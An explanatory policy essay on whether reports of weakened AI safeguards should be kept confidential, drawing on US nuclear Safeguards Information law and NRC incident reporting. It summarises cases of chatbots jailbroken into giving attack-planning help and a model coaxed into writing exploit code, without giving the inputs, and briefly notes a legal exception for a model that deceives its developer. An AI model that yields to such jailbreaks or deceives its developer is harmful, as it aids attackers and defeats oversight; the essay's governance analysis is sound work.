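# Confidentiality of reports on weakened AI safeguards, and how nuclear regulation handles the same problem

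## Why a report of a weakened AI safeguard can be both useful and dangerous

AI safeguards are measures that stop people from misusing or stealing an AI system, and that stop the system itself from acting harmfully. They include refusal training, which teaches a model to turn down certain requests; filters on the model's inputs and outputs; and limits on access to the files that store the model. When a safeguard weakens or fails, someone has to decide who should be told. A regulator can use a report of the failure to check the repair, and other developers can use it to look for the same fault in their own systems. The public can also learn from it whether the product was as safe as the company said. But if the weakness hasn't been fixed, the report may show attackers what to target.

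The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees civilian nuclear plants and radioactive materials, has faced this choice for decades. It publishes reports of safety problems, such as a faulty valve, and withholds the details of security problems, such as a hole in a fence. Whether AI oversight can use the same rule depends on how well the rule has worked for reactors, and on whether a weakened AI safeguard is more like a safety problem or a security problem.

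### How AI safeguards work and weaken

Developers layer safeguards because they expect each one to miss something. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes these layers. Anthropic trains the model to decline dangerous requests. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, monitor each conversation in real time and block the model's answer when a request or an output looks harmful. Staff also review past use for patterns of misuse. A follow-up post adds access controls to the list. Anthropic runs a separate classifier for biology, which it at first made very broad so that it could release the model while it worked on a more precise version. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Security* describes the same approach at nuclear power plants, where guards and barriers work in layers much as duplicate back-up systems do for safety.

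A *degraded safeguard* is one that is missing, switched off or weaker than its developer has said. A filter that went down overnight counts even if nobody made a dangerous request during that time and no harm followed. The definition refers to the developer's own statements because every filter lets something through. Anthropic acknowledges that it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to *jailbreaks*, inputs that get a model to give help its developer trained or filtered it to refuse. A single failure is therefore less significant than a filter performing much worse than its developer has said.

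Some jailbreaks unlock much more than others. As a safety margin, Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and a minor jailbreak gets only those requests through. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, while a *universal jailbreak* works across many requests and unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours. Models also differ in how hard they are to jailbreak. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI measured what it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the attacks, but Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300.

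A safeguard can also work at first and fail later in the same conversation. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a covert test by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US Congress's watchdog. All four chatbots refused to help with violence or damage to infrastructure. The investigators kept going, and in under 12 hours per platform they got information from all four that the GAO judged viable for planning an attack.

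Fixing a gap in the security of *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, helps only if nobody has already copied them. A developer can stop misuse through a jailbreak even after it starts, because the requests still go to the developer's computers. The developer can improve the filter, close the account or, at worst, take the model offline. But someone who copies the weights can run the model elsewhere without any of the developer's safeguards, and later repairs don't affect that copy.

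### The Fable 5 report

A case from June 2026 shows that a report of a weakened safeguard can be useful and still cause considerable disruption. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to a Wall Street Journal account relayed by SiliconANGLE (2026), Amazon's chief executive called the Treasury Secretary and other officials about it. On 12 June the government put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a related model with fewer restrictions. The order barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

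Less than three weeks after the report, Anthropic had responded by training a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more innocent coding requests. The government then lifted the controls on 30 June.

Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the hole was. Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models and found that many weaker ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, wrote that the White House had asked Anthropic's chief executive to patch or withdraw the model and that the chief executive had declined. Anthropic disputed this account. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official complains that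 the company did not take the request seriously enough, while a source close to Anthropic says its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. A reader cannot tell from these statements alone who was right.

Part of the problem was that the industry had no agreed scale for how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since drafted one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, running from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Assessors score how much new capability the jailbreak gives an attacker, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to use, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. On that last measure, a technique that is already public gets the highest score, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. This makes sense because attackers can't use a technique they don't have. But it also means that publishing a technique can raise its severity rating,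 so the scale has confidentiality built in before anyone has debated whether confidentiality is a good idea.

### Safety and security

The nuclear rule depends on the distinction between accidents and attacks. The IAEA (International Atomic Energy Agency) defines nuclear safety as achieving proper operating conditions, preventing accidents and mitigating their consequences, so a corroded pipe is a safety problem. It defines nuclear security as preventing, detecting and responding to criminal or intentional unauthorised acts. Security problems therefore include a guard post that an intruder could walk past.

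The *licensee* is responsible for dealing with both kinds of problem. The NRC's *Licensee* page defines this as a company or other body with a licence to build or run a nuclear facility, or to hold and handle nuclear material. Some licences come from states that have an agreement with the NRC. In AI, "safeguards" covers protections of every sort, while the NRC's *Nuclear Security and Safeguards* page uses the word for guarding against theft and sabotage. The legal category called Safeguards Information takes its name from the nuclear sense and covers nuclear security details that nobody may disclose without authorisation.

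On the safety side, *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) cites a notice that a utility sent the NRC in 2024. Secondary containment, a structure that helps keep radioactive material in if a reactor core melts down, had been out of action for eight hours at one of its plants. The utility had to report this even though there was no sign of a meltdown. Anyone can search such notices through the NRC's *Reports Associated with Events* page.

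The nuclear distinction between safety and security blurs when applied to AI safeguards. A misuse filter can fail by accident, for example through a botched software update, but because its main job is to resist people who want to get past it, the accident also leaves a security hole until it is fixed. People looking for a jailbreak read about other people's jailbreaks, whereas a reactor core's behaviour doesn't depend on what the NRC publishes. The IAEA warns that there is no exact line between safety and security even for nuclear plants, and it names access controls and engineering design among the areas where the two overlap. The overlap looks much larger for AI, so a rule of publishing safety reports and withholding security reports could end up withholding nearly everything.

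### Who needs the report

A regulator needs the most detail: how the weakness works, when it began, whether anyone used it, and what the company has done since. It cannot test the repair itself without knowing how to exploit the weakness. Ortega would go further and let a government agency investigate the cause and then order every relevant developer to strengthen its defences, which would require a much more detailed report than a one-line notice.

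Other developers want to know whether their own models have the same fault, but at present they have no dependable way of finding out. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the rules of twenty jurisdictions, including the European Union, that have no leading AI developer of their own. None of those rules creates a body to combine reports from different companies, so nobody is responsible for noticing when the same failure appears in several models.

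Independent researchers often find the weakness themselves, so they write reports as well as read them. Outsiders and staff catch many problems that automated monitors miss. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. To check a company's claim that it has fixed a weakness, a researcher needs enough detail to try the attack again.

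Customers don't need that information. A hospital or software firm that has built a product on the model needs to know whether the safeguard was down while its users were relying on it, and whether the fix will change how the model behaves. The new Fable 5 classifier changed the model's behavior for programmers.

The public, and the journalists and legislators who act on its behalf, mostly need to know whether the company told the truth, how long it took to act, and whether such problems keep happening. Answering these questions requires the company's name and some dates. The answers can also have legal consequences. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, point out that the US Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that conceals known security weaknesses or makes inaccurate claims about its safeguards, though someone has to discover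 this first.

### One developer, three findings

Suppose an AI developer learns three things on the same day. A universal jailbreak defeats its biological-misuse filter, an access control on its stored weights has had the wrong settings for three weeks, and one of its filters was off for three hours last month but is working again. A full report of each would contain the following.

| | Jailbreak | Weights gap | Filter outage |
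|---|---|---|---|
| **Technique** | The inputs that get past the filter | How an intruder could use the wrong settings to reach the files | None needed while the filter was off |
| **Component** | Biological-misuse filter | Access control on stored weights | The filter that went down |
| **Duration** | Unknown, perhaps since release | Three weeks | Three hours |
| **Severity** | High, because one method opens many requests | Slight if nobody got in, extreme if someone copied the weights | Depends on what users asked in those hours |
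| **Fix status** | Open, and possibly slow to fix | Open on the day of discovery but quick to correct | Closed |
| **Company** | Named | Named | Named |

The jailbreak is the hardest of the three cases because the technique is the detail that both an attacker and another developer would want most. With the weights gap, the fix status is more of a worry, because the word "open" beside a company's name could prompt people to search for the gap even if the report left out everything else. An attacker would gain very little from a report of the outage, since the filter is back. A full report would mainly damage the company's reputation, but the company might still describe it as sensitive.

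### Four ways to hold something back

*Delayed publication* means releasing all or nearly all of a report after a fix or on a set date. The GAO dated its chatbot report 16 October 2026 and the public saw it on 18 November, so a gap of about a month has a precedent, whatever the reason for that one.

*Redacted publication* means releasing the report promptly with the parts useful to an attacker removed. Companies already do something close to this. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is the public version of an internal document about protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. According to its opening note, the internal version has more detail on sensitive matters. These include information that could help attackers, but also proprietary company information and unfinished analyses, which are withheld for other reasons.

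Under *regulator-only reporting*, the report goes to a public authority and is exempt from release to anyone else. The EU's system is already close to this in practice. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), companies' reports of serious incidents go to different parts of the system, and no authority has a mandate to combine them or share them with the public.

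*Aggregate reporting* replaces individual reports with totals or anonymised summaries. For example, a regulator might announce that it had received reports of eleven filter outages in a quarter, without naming anyone. These methods can also be combined. The developer in the example could give the regulator full details on the first day, send its customers a redacted notice, and publish the rest once the repair has proved effective.

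### What the law requires now

Often there is no report to publish or withhold when a weakened safeguard has not yet caused harm. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) finds that reporting duties in EU and Californian law mostly begin with confirmed harm, with a narrow exception in California for a model that deceives its own developer. Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty to report a near miss in any of the twenty jurisdictions they studied. Merken and Scarcella explain that the United States has no broad rule requiring developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet done concrete harm, although a member of Congress has proposed one.

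If the developer in the example knows of no harm from any of its three findings, it could probably keep all of them to itself without breaking a reporting law. The confidentiality of such reports therefore depends partly on future legislation, for which Ortega offers one model. Before release, a developer would have to set out a structured argument that its system poses no unacceptable threat to national security. It would then have 24 hours to tell a government agency about any event that weakens a claim in that argument. The developer in the example would clearly have to report the jailbreak, and would have to report the weights gap and the outage if its argument relied on the affected controls. Ortega admits that the scheme gives companies a reason to claim as little as possible, so he suggests that the agency review each argument before release to stop companies from avoiding the duty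 by leaving out important claims.

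## What US nuclear law protects as Safeguards Information

A reporting duty like the one Ortega proposes would give a government agency a file of weaknesses, some of them not yet fixed, and someone would have to decide how much of it the public may read. For nuclear plants, Congress addressed this question in section 147 of the Atomic Energy Act, which directs the NRC to prevent the unauthorised disclosure of *Safeguards Information* (SGI). SGI is not classified, but anyone who wilfully breaks the NRC's rules on it commits a felony.

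### The definition in section 147

Under section 147, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Safeguards information*, information must identify the detailed security arrangements of a particular licensee or licence applicant to count as SGI. These include how a plant guards and keeps count of its *special nuclear material* (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), how a company protects significant quantities of other radioactive material, and where a plant keeps the equipment vital to its safety. For example, a patrol schedule for a named plant is specific enough to qualify, unlike a statement that nuclear plants employ armed guards.

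The NRC must also determine that disclosure "could reasonably be expected" to do significant harm to public health and safety or to national defence by significantly increasing the likelihood of theft, diversion or sabotage. (Diversion means moving nuclear material out of its authorised use.) The NRC doesn't have to prove that an attack would follow. But a report that would only embarrass a company, lower its share price or frighten its neighbours doesn't qualify, because none of those harms results from theft, diversion or sabotage.

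The law does not quantify "significantly". One commenter asked the NRC to define a "significant adverse effect". In reply, the agency's *Protection of Safeguards Information* (2006), a revised draft of the current rules, defined it as one that could significantly increase the likelihood of such effects, which is close to circular. The lack of a clear definition hardly matters for a patrol schedule, since few people outside the plant have any use for one except to attack the plant. It would matter more for AI, where a company and a government can disagree about how much a weakness helps an attacker, as Anthropic and the White House did over Fable 5.

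Congress also requires the NRC to apply only the minimum restrictions needed to protect the public and national defence. Each time the agency issues a regulation or order on SGI, it must send Congress a report that identifies the type of information it means to protect, justifies its finding that disclosure would make theft, diversion or sabotage significantly more likely, and justifies its claim that the restrictions are the minimum, including by setting out alternatives. Congress does not have to approve the report before the rule takes effect. Section 147 also gives the NRC no power to withhold the routes and quantities of nuclear shipments, although the agency does protect their schedules until shortly after a series of shipments ends.

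The NRC had to defend its reading of these limits when it widened the SGI rules after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Its first draft, in 2005, drew 25 comment letters and another 622 nearly identical ones. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO, 2005), a watchdog group that had investigated nuclear plants since the mid-1990s, opposed the expansion. Some commenters complained that the category now covered virtually anything the NRC wanted to withhold. The NRC rejected that charge but narrowed the draft. It removed emergency planning procedures from the list and limited the entry on engineering and safety analyses to those that reveal site-specific details. In the final version, *Protection of Safeguards Information* (2008), the NRC said that what remained was the minimum it found necessary.

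Public comment therefore led the NRC to narrow the categories, but it does little for a person who thinks a company has wrongly marked a particular document as Safeguards Information. Commenters asked for a way to appeal individual decisions, but the NRC refused, saying that section 147 did not require an appeal process and that one would be cumbersome and expensive to run. A court can still review whether the NRC has applied section 147 correctly, but few people will sue over a single inspection report.

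### What the rules cover, and how people must handle it

Section 73.22 of the NRC's regulations, *Protection of Safeguards Information* in the Code of Federal Regulations, contains the detailed list. It covers a site's overall security plan, alarm layouts, patrol routes, lock combinations, duress codes (signals that a guard is acting under threat), and the size, weapons and arrival times of the forces that would respond to an attack. It also covers the NRC's detailed description of the attackers a plant must be ready for. Further entries deal with transport, inspection reports and any letter that repeats protected details. The last entry lets the NRC add other information by order or regulation if it falls within section 147.

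Drawings and alarm layouts count as Safeguards Information only if the public can't easily discern what they show. The NRC added that condition after a commenter pointed out that fences, barriers and guard posts are in plain view.

To see SGI, a person needs an FBI criminal history check, a wider background check that establishes trustworthiness, and a *need to know*. Some officials, such as members of Congress and police officers, are exempt from the checks but must still have a need to know. An NRC staff directive (NRC, 2014), with a listed expiry date of 2019, bases the need to know on a person's official, contractual or licensee duties, which most journalists and neighbours of a plant don't have. Under the directive, staff may let an outsider whose need they accept see SGI, but normally only on NRC property, under direct observation and without making copies.

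The Code of Federal Regulations sets strict rules for handling SGI. Whoever prepares an SGI document must mark the top and bottom of every page. The first page must include the name of the person who decided that the document contains SGI, the date of that decision and a warning of civil and criminal penalties. Anyone who leaves the document unattended must lock it in a security container that doesn't identify its contents, and anyone who sends it by post must use two sealed envelopes. A computer that processes SGI must not be connected to a network that unauthorised people can use.

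These burdens give companies a reason not to mark documents carelessly. But companies also have a reason to over-mark, because doing so carries no prison sentence. The NRC acknowledged this "err on the safe side" tendency and said it would consider changes if overuse became a problem. To designate SGI, the NRC's own staff must take a training course and renew their authority every year, according to the NRC directive. The 2008 rules set no particular qualifications for the people who designate SGI at a licensee.

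A document must leave the SGI category when it no longer meets the criteria, a step the NRC calls *decontrol*. The NRC must authorise this unless the holder consults the person or organisation that made the original decision. Whoever decontrols a document must make sure its contents don't reveal SGI when combined with other public material. SGI status has no expiry date. When a commenter suggested a fixed period, such as six months, the NRC replied that the status was not permanent and pointed to a planned review of documents ten years old or more. The decontrol paragraph in force in July 2026 doesn't provide for such a review, so a document can keep its status simply because nobody looks at it again.

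Some of this may soon change. In June 2026, the NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* proposed revising the agency's physical security rules, including those on handling SGI, as part of a broader effort to reduce the burden on industry.

### Defects before and after repair

Paragraph (a)(3) of section 73.22, on inspections, audits and evaluations, is the part most relevant to AI. It protects the portions of a report that describe a company's physical security system in detail, whether or not anything is wrong with it, and the portions that disclose defects, weaknesses or vulnerabilities the company has not yet corrected. For example, if an inspector finds a broken camera on the north fence, the public can't read about it at least until the camera is fixed.

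Even after the camera is repaired, someone must assess the disclosure before the report can be released, considering factors such as "trending analyses" and the effect on licensees with similar security systems. The paragraph doesn't specify who carries out the assessment, how long it may take, or what happens if the answer is unclear. A separate clause allows the release of investigation reports that contain only general information once the repairs are complete, unless another law prevents it.

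An earlier version of the rule protected information about uncorrected defects but, as the NRC described it, provided for its release after the repair. The 2005 draft removed the distinction between corrected and uncorrected defects. After a commenter asked for it back, the NRC restored it in part, adding that disclosure would not be automatic. The agency described this as consistent with its policy of releasing more security information to the public. The revised rule did allow more disclosure than the 2005 draft, but less than the earlier version.

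Both named factors make sense. Section 73.22 doesn't define "trending analyses", but one natural reading is that a series of repaired defects can reveal something that no single report would. If a plant's cameras fail after every heavy storm, an attacker could learn from five reports of repaired cameras to wait for bad weather. The second factor matters because a fault repaired at one plant may still be unrepaired at another that bought the same equipment. In both cases, details of a corrected defect stay secret because they could reveal a weakness that hasn't been corrected.

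### Classified information, SGI and the tiers below it

SGI is one of several kinds of protected nuclear information, and they have different legal bases and different tests.

| | Legal basis | Test for withholding | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Classified information** | A government-wide executive order; the Atomic Energy Act for nuclear secrets called Restricted Data | Expected damage to national security; for Restricted Data, the subject matter | People with a security clearance and a need to know |
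| **SGI** | Section 147 and 10 CFR 73.22 | Significantly greater likelihood of theft, diversion or sabotage, with significant harm | People with a need to know who pass an FBI check and a background check |
| **SGI-Modified Handling** | Section 147 and 10 CFR 73.23 | Same as SGI, but for material where the NRC expects less harm | Same as SGI |
| **Security-related information** | 10 CFR 2.390 and NRC policy | Could reasonably be expected to be useful to a potential adversary | People who need it for official business; no clearance |

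SGI-Modified Handling covers research reactors and companies that hold certain quantities of radioactive material, among others. Its requirements are lighter. Under section 73.23, as published by FindLaw, a company can use a locked file drawer instead of a security container, and a password or encryption instead of an isolated computer. The rule on corrected and uncorrected defects is the same as for other SGI. Commenters suggested that lower risk should mean greater public access, but the NRC answered that this information is still SGI, so the lighter requirements don't give the public any more access.

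Security-related information is the bigger step down. An NRC policy lists it among nine groups of sensitive information that fall below SGI, alongside proprietary business information and personal data. Staff who mishandle it can be disciplined or even fired. The test for withholding it is far easier to meet than the one in section 147, because it doesn't require a link to theft, diversion or sabotage, or a significant effect. Much ordinary information would be useful to an adversary, such as a site map or the time of a shift change.

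A document that is not SGI can therefore still be withheld from the public. For example, the NRC said in 2008 that the limits a licence sets on the amount of radioactive material are generally not SGI, but that the agency may withhold information about how much a company actually has if disclosure would raise security concerns.

Applying the lower of these tests to AI would be a mistake. Almost any fact about a weakened AI safeguard, including the company's name, could be useful to an attacker, so the "useful" test would justify withholding nearly everything. Section 147 at least requires an agency to explain how disclosure leads to a specific kind of attack.

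### The three AI findings under the same test

The developer in the earlier example has a universal jailbreak that defeats its biological-misuse filter, a three-week-old gap in the access controls on its model weights, and a three-hour filter outage that is already over. To apply section 147 to these problems, "licensee" has to become "developer" and "security measures" has to become "AI safeguards". Among the harms the section lists, theft carries over well to copying model weights, and sabotage to tampering with a model. Neither covers a jailbreak, because the attacker uses the product through ordinary access and doesn't take or break anything. Diversion is the nearest match but fits poorly, so an AI law would have to add serious misuse to the list.

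With that addition, the jailbreak technique would probably qualify until the vulnerability is fixed. But disclosure must significantly increase the likelihood of harm, so the answer depends on what attackers can already do. FAR.AI's tests showed that some leading models are already easy to jailbreak. Publishing another technique for one of them adds little danger, while publishing the first reliable technique for a model that has resisted every earlier attempt could add a great deal. The companies with the weakest safeguards would then get the least secrecy, which seems right, since a company should not be able to cite its own poor protection as a reason to keep the public from hearing about it.

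The Fable 5 case would have been hard to decide. If Anthropic was right that other models could write the same exploit code, publishing the technique would have given attackers little they could not get elsewhere, and the technique should have failed the test. The government evidently thought the weakness was more serious. The word "significantly" in a statute would not have settled that disagreement, so much would depend on who made the determination and whether anyone outside could challenge it.

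Even when the technique qualifies for protection, most of the report describing it would not. An attacker who learns that a named company's biological filter has a universal jailbreak still has to find the jailbreak. The news might encourage some people to look, but people are already looking for jailbreaks in every leading model. An agency required to apply the minimum restrictions would struggle to justify hiding the company's name, the date of discovery or the severity of the problem.

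The weights gap is the closest match to a nuclear security defect because the danger is theft, the wrong setting belongs to one identified company, and outsiders can't see it. While the gap is open, a description of it clearly meets the test. After the repair, the parts of the report that explain how the company lays out its access controls would stay protected, as a plant's alarm layout does. But if someone copied the weights during those three weeks, the company should not be able to use the rule to conceal that fact, because announcing a theft that has already happened does not make it more likely.

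The filter outage fails the test. Nobody needed a technique to get past the filter while it was off, and it is now back on. The nuclear rule would treat the outage as a corrected defect and call for an assessment. A single outage reveals nothing useful to an attacker, but a series might if the filter tends to go down whenever the company installs an update, because an attacker could then watch for the next update. In that case, an assessor might withhold the exact times but still publish the number and length of the outages.

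Two features of SGI would not carry over well to AI. The first is its emphasis on identifying a particular licensee. Details of a broken camera are much less useful to an intruder who doesn't know which plant it is at, but a jailbreak with the company's name removed is still dangerous, because anyone can try it on all the leading models in an afternoon. The NRC has faced a milder version of this problem. It insisted on protecting some generic documents, such as its guidance on the attackers that plants must prepare for, because they apply to many licensees and could help someone work out those licensees' security measures. An AI definition would have to protect the working method, whether or not the document names a company.

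The second is the handling rules. A security manager can plan a fence repair from a paper kept in a safe, but engineers fixing a filter need to run the jailbreak against the model many times and may need to train a new classifier on it, as Anthropic did for Fable 5. They could hardly do that on a computer cut off from the company's network. An agency that copied the storage rules of section 73.22 would slow the repair and leave the weakness open for longer. The minimum-restrictions duty should rule that out, and lighter rules closer to those for SGI-Modified Handling would suit AI better.

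### When several models share a weakness

The NRC can assess the effect on licensees with similar systems because the United States has fewer than a hundred operating power reactors, their owners all hold licences, and the NRC inspects their security. If a repaired fault might exist elsewhere, the agency can ask the other plants to check and can find out when they have finished.

AI models can share a weakness in several ways. Two versions of a model may run behind the same filter. A hospital and a bank may have built products on the same model, so a repair by the developer fixes both. Or two rival companies may have trained their models in similar ways, so a jailbreak for one also works on the other. Weaknesses are hardest to fix in a model whose weights are free to download, because its developer can release a better version but can't repair the copies already on other people's computers.

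Taken literally, the nuclear rule could then keep an AI weakness secret indefinitely. Even after the developer in the example fixes its biological filter, an assessor would find that some similar system still has the fault, because there will always be a downloadable model that does. An AI law would need a narrower definition of similarity. One workable definition would count another model as similar only if a test shows that the same technique gets seriously harmful help from it, its developer can repair it, and attackers don't already have an equally easy way to break it. The third condition matters because secrecy does little to protect a model that anyone can already break easily.

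The developer can't run those tests alone, since it may not know how its rivals' filters work and has a commercial interest in the result. The natural choice is a body that combines reports from different companies, but Schwab and colleagues found no such body anywhere they looked. Without one, nobody could properly assess similar systems, and a company could claim that a repaired weakness must stay secret to protect others it doesn't name.

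### Whom the rule could bind

Section 147 applies to more than nuclear companies. Its civil penalties cover any person who breaks the rules, "whether or not a licensee", and the NRC applies its requirements to anyone who produces, receives or acquires SGI. Former employees remain bound after they leave. The word "produces" is important for AI because it extends the rules to people who work out the information themselves, as well as those entrusted with it.

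Most SGI comes from insiders, since few outsiders can learn a plant's duress codes without a leak or a break-in. AI weaknesses, however, are often found by outsiders. Researchers at Amazon found the Fable 5 weakness, and a student with an ordinary account might find the next one. A rule that bound only developers would leave these people free to publish, so it would protect a technique only if the developer found it first or the outsider chose to keep it secret.

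Requiring developers, their staff and their contractors to keep reports confidential would still be useful, because they hold the most detailed ones, which describe failed repairs and the layout of the access controls. Regulators and paid testers could accept the same duty as a condition of seeing those reports. Since the United States does not license AI developers, Congress would first have to define which companies the law covers, perhaps by the capabilities of their models.

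A similar law for AI should also stop protecting a technique once it is public. SGI remains SGI even after a newspaper publishes it, and under the NRC directive, staff were to neither confirm nor deny it. That policy makes sense for a guard schedule, because readers can't tell whether a published schedule is real unless an official confirms it. But anyone can check a published jailbreak by typing it in, so requiring the developer to answer "no comment" wouldn't hinder attackers and would keep customers and other developers from getting the warning they need.

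### Outside finders and free speech

A law that barred outside researchers from publishing their own discoveries would face a serious free-speech objection. Such a researcher hasn't stolen information or agreed to keep it secret. She wants to report truthfully what happened when she used a product sold to the public, and the US Supreme Court is wary of punishing people in that position. In *Landmark Communications v. Virginia* (1978), it held that a state could not punish a newspaper for accurately reporting on a confidential inquiry into a judge, even though the state could keep its own proceedings confidential. By the same reasoning, a government might be able to stop its own staff and a developer's employees from disclosing facts, but not an outsider who found the same facts independently.

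The history of SGI shows how such a power can be used against critics. POGO wrote to the NRC about weak security at Indian Point, a nuclear plant near New York City. POGO says the NRC replied by demanding that it not make the letter public and threatening it with civil and criminal sanctions. It also says the agency claimed to have no obligation to identify which passages were sensitive. This is only POGO's side of the story, and POGO believed the NRC was trying to stifle it. But the difficulty is real, because a critic who doesn't know which passages are illegal to publish can be sure of obeying the law only by withholding the whole document.

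Even without a threat, people who fear a penalty tend to withhold too much. During the 2008 rulemaking, one state warned that this fear would lead outside parties in licensing hearings to mark too much of their own analyses as SGI. It suggested letting them file documents labelled as possibly containing SGI until NRC staff could check. The NRC declined, saying the parties should decide for themselves whether their analyses contained SGI, though its staff would give advice on request. An independent AI researcher under a similar law would have to make the same decision, probably without a lawyer, and could face a felony charge if she got it wrong.

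Supporters of a ban can reasonably reply that a working universal jailbreak for biological weapons is more like a lock combination than an opinion, since most of its value to a reader lies in using it. A narrow law could cover only the working inputs, only for the most serious kinds of misuse, and only until the developer has fixed the vulnerability. The researcher could still publish the company's name, the date, what the model produced and how badly she thinks the company behaved. The law could also require the government to identify the exact passages it objects to and defend its decision quickly before a judge. Nuclear law has a precedent for stopping an outsider from publishing. In 1979 a federal judge, relying on the Atomic Energy Act, barred *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, although its author said he had used only unclassified sources.

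The reply addresses much of the objection, since such a narrow ban would still allow most criticism. It is weaker on whether the ban would work. The government dropped the *Progressive* case after about six months, when a newspaper printed much of the same information. Rediscovering a jailbreak takes far less expertise than working out the design of a hydrogen bomb, and the person who finds it may be anonymous or live abroad. An American ban would mainly restrain law-abiding American researchers, who are also the most likely to tell the developer first.

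On balance, it is better to bind outsiders to silence only when they have agreed to it. A developer can offer a researcher payment, early access or credit for keeping the technique secret for a fixed period, as long as the agreement lets her report the weakness to a regulator. If the student with the ordinary account turns the offer down, the developer can ask but not require her to wait until the filter is fixed.

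## How the NRC publishes safety reports and withholds security reports

Section 147 protects a plant's security plans, but the NRC also regularly receives reports of problems at plants. Companies telephone the same operations centre to report a safety problem, such as a corroded reactor vessel, or a security problem, such as a failed fence alarm. In both cases they normally follow up in writing within 60 days, on the same form. The public can read nearly everything about the corrosion but almost nothing about the alarm failure.

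### A degraded safety barrier

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid from leaking coolant had eaten through more than six inches of steel over several years. Only a stainless steel lining, less than half an inch thick, held the coolant in. The reactor was shut down for refuelling at the time. If the lining had burst while the reactor was running, coolant would have poured out of the vessel at high pressure.

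The vessel is one of the barriers that keep radioactive material inside a plant. The eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, the official online text of 10 CFR 50.72, gives a company eight hours to telephone the NRC about serious degradation of a principal safety barrier. The deadline is one hour after declaring an emergency and four hours after starting a shutdown that the plant's operating limits require. The four-hour deadline also applies when the company plans a press release about an event that affects public health, presumably so that the NRC doesn't learn of the problem from the news.

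A written licensee event report must follow within 60 days of the discovery. The eCFR's *Licensee event report system* (10 CFR 50.73) requires the company to explain what happened clearly enough for a reader who understands reactors but doesn't know this one. The company must give dates and times, the cause of each failure if known, how it found the problem and what it will do to prevent a repeat. It must also assess the safety consequences and mention similar events at the plant. For each component that failed, it must give the manufacturer and model number, so another plant can check whether it has the same part. The report also includes the name and telephone number of someone who can answer questions.

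The NRC's general disclosure rule, 10 CFR 2.390, makes correspondence about a licence public unless an exemption applies. Usually no exemption covers a safety problem, so the NRC posts both the telephone notice and the written report. Neither reporting rule itself requires the NRC to publish them.

FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, filed its report in April 2002. By then the NRC had written to the operators of similar reactors to ask about the condition of their vessel lids. Other operators could use the information immediately, but an intruder could do little with it because the cavity was inside a thick concrete containment building and the reactor was off.

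However, public reporting didn't reveal the corrosion early. The duty to report starts when the company discovers a problem, and the acid had been corroding the lid for years before anyone at Davis-Besse cleaned and properly inspected it. The NRC later fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million, in part for giving the agency inaccurate information about the lid.

### A failed security system

Suppose a camera on a plant's fence fails. The plant's security plan sets a deadline for putting a substitute in place, such as a guard. Under the eCFR's *Security Notifications, Reports, and Recordkeeping* (2023), a company that meets this deadline only has to record the failure in its own files within 24 hours. It doesn't have to tell the NRC, although an inspector may find the entry later.

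If the company misses the deadline and an intruder could have got in undetected, it must telephone the NRC within eight hours of discovering the failure. It has four hours to report a previously unrecognised vulnerability that could stop its guards from carrying out their defence plan, an unauthorised person entering or trying to enter a protected area, or a police response that could prompt questions from the media. It has one hour to report an attempted theft of nuclear material and 15 minutes to report an attack that is under way or about to begin. The eCFR's *Cyber security event notifications* sets a separate notification rule for cybersecurity.

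The written report is due within 60 days of the call, with a copy to the director of the NRC's security office. It includes much of the same information as a safety report, including dates, affected equipment, root cause, human errors and repairs. The company must also state whether the failure has happened before, whether earlier repairs were inadequate and what temporary protection it put in place. Unlike a safety report, it doesn't have to include the manufacturer and model number of the failed part. The report must make sense to a reader who understands security but doesn't know the plant, though hardly anyone outside the NRC will read it.

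None of these rules provides for publication. If the report contains SGI, the strict handling rules apply. If it doesn't, the NRC can still withhold it as security-related information.

| | Degraded safety barrier | Failed security system |
|---|---|---|
| **Rules** | 10 CFR 50.72 and 50.73 | 10 CFR 73.1200 and 73.1205 |
| **First notice** | Telephone call within 8 hours | Telephone call within 8 hours, or only a log entry if a substitute was in place on time |
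| **Written report** | Within 60 days of discovery | Within 60 days of the call |
| **Recipients** | NRC | NRC, with a copy to its security office |
| **Distinctive contents** | Safety consequences; maker and model of failed parts | Temporary protection; whether the failure is a recurring one |
| **What the public sees** | Normally the notice and the full report | Little or nothing about the weakness |

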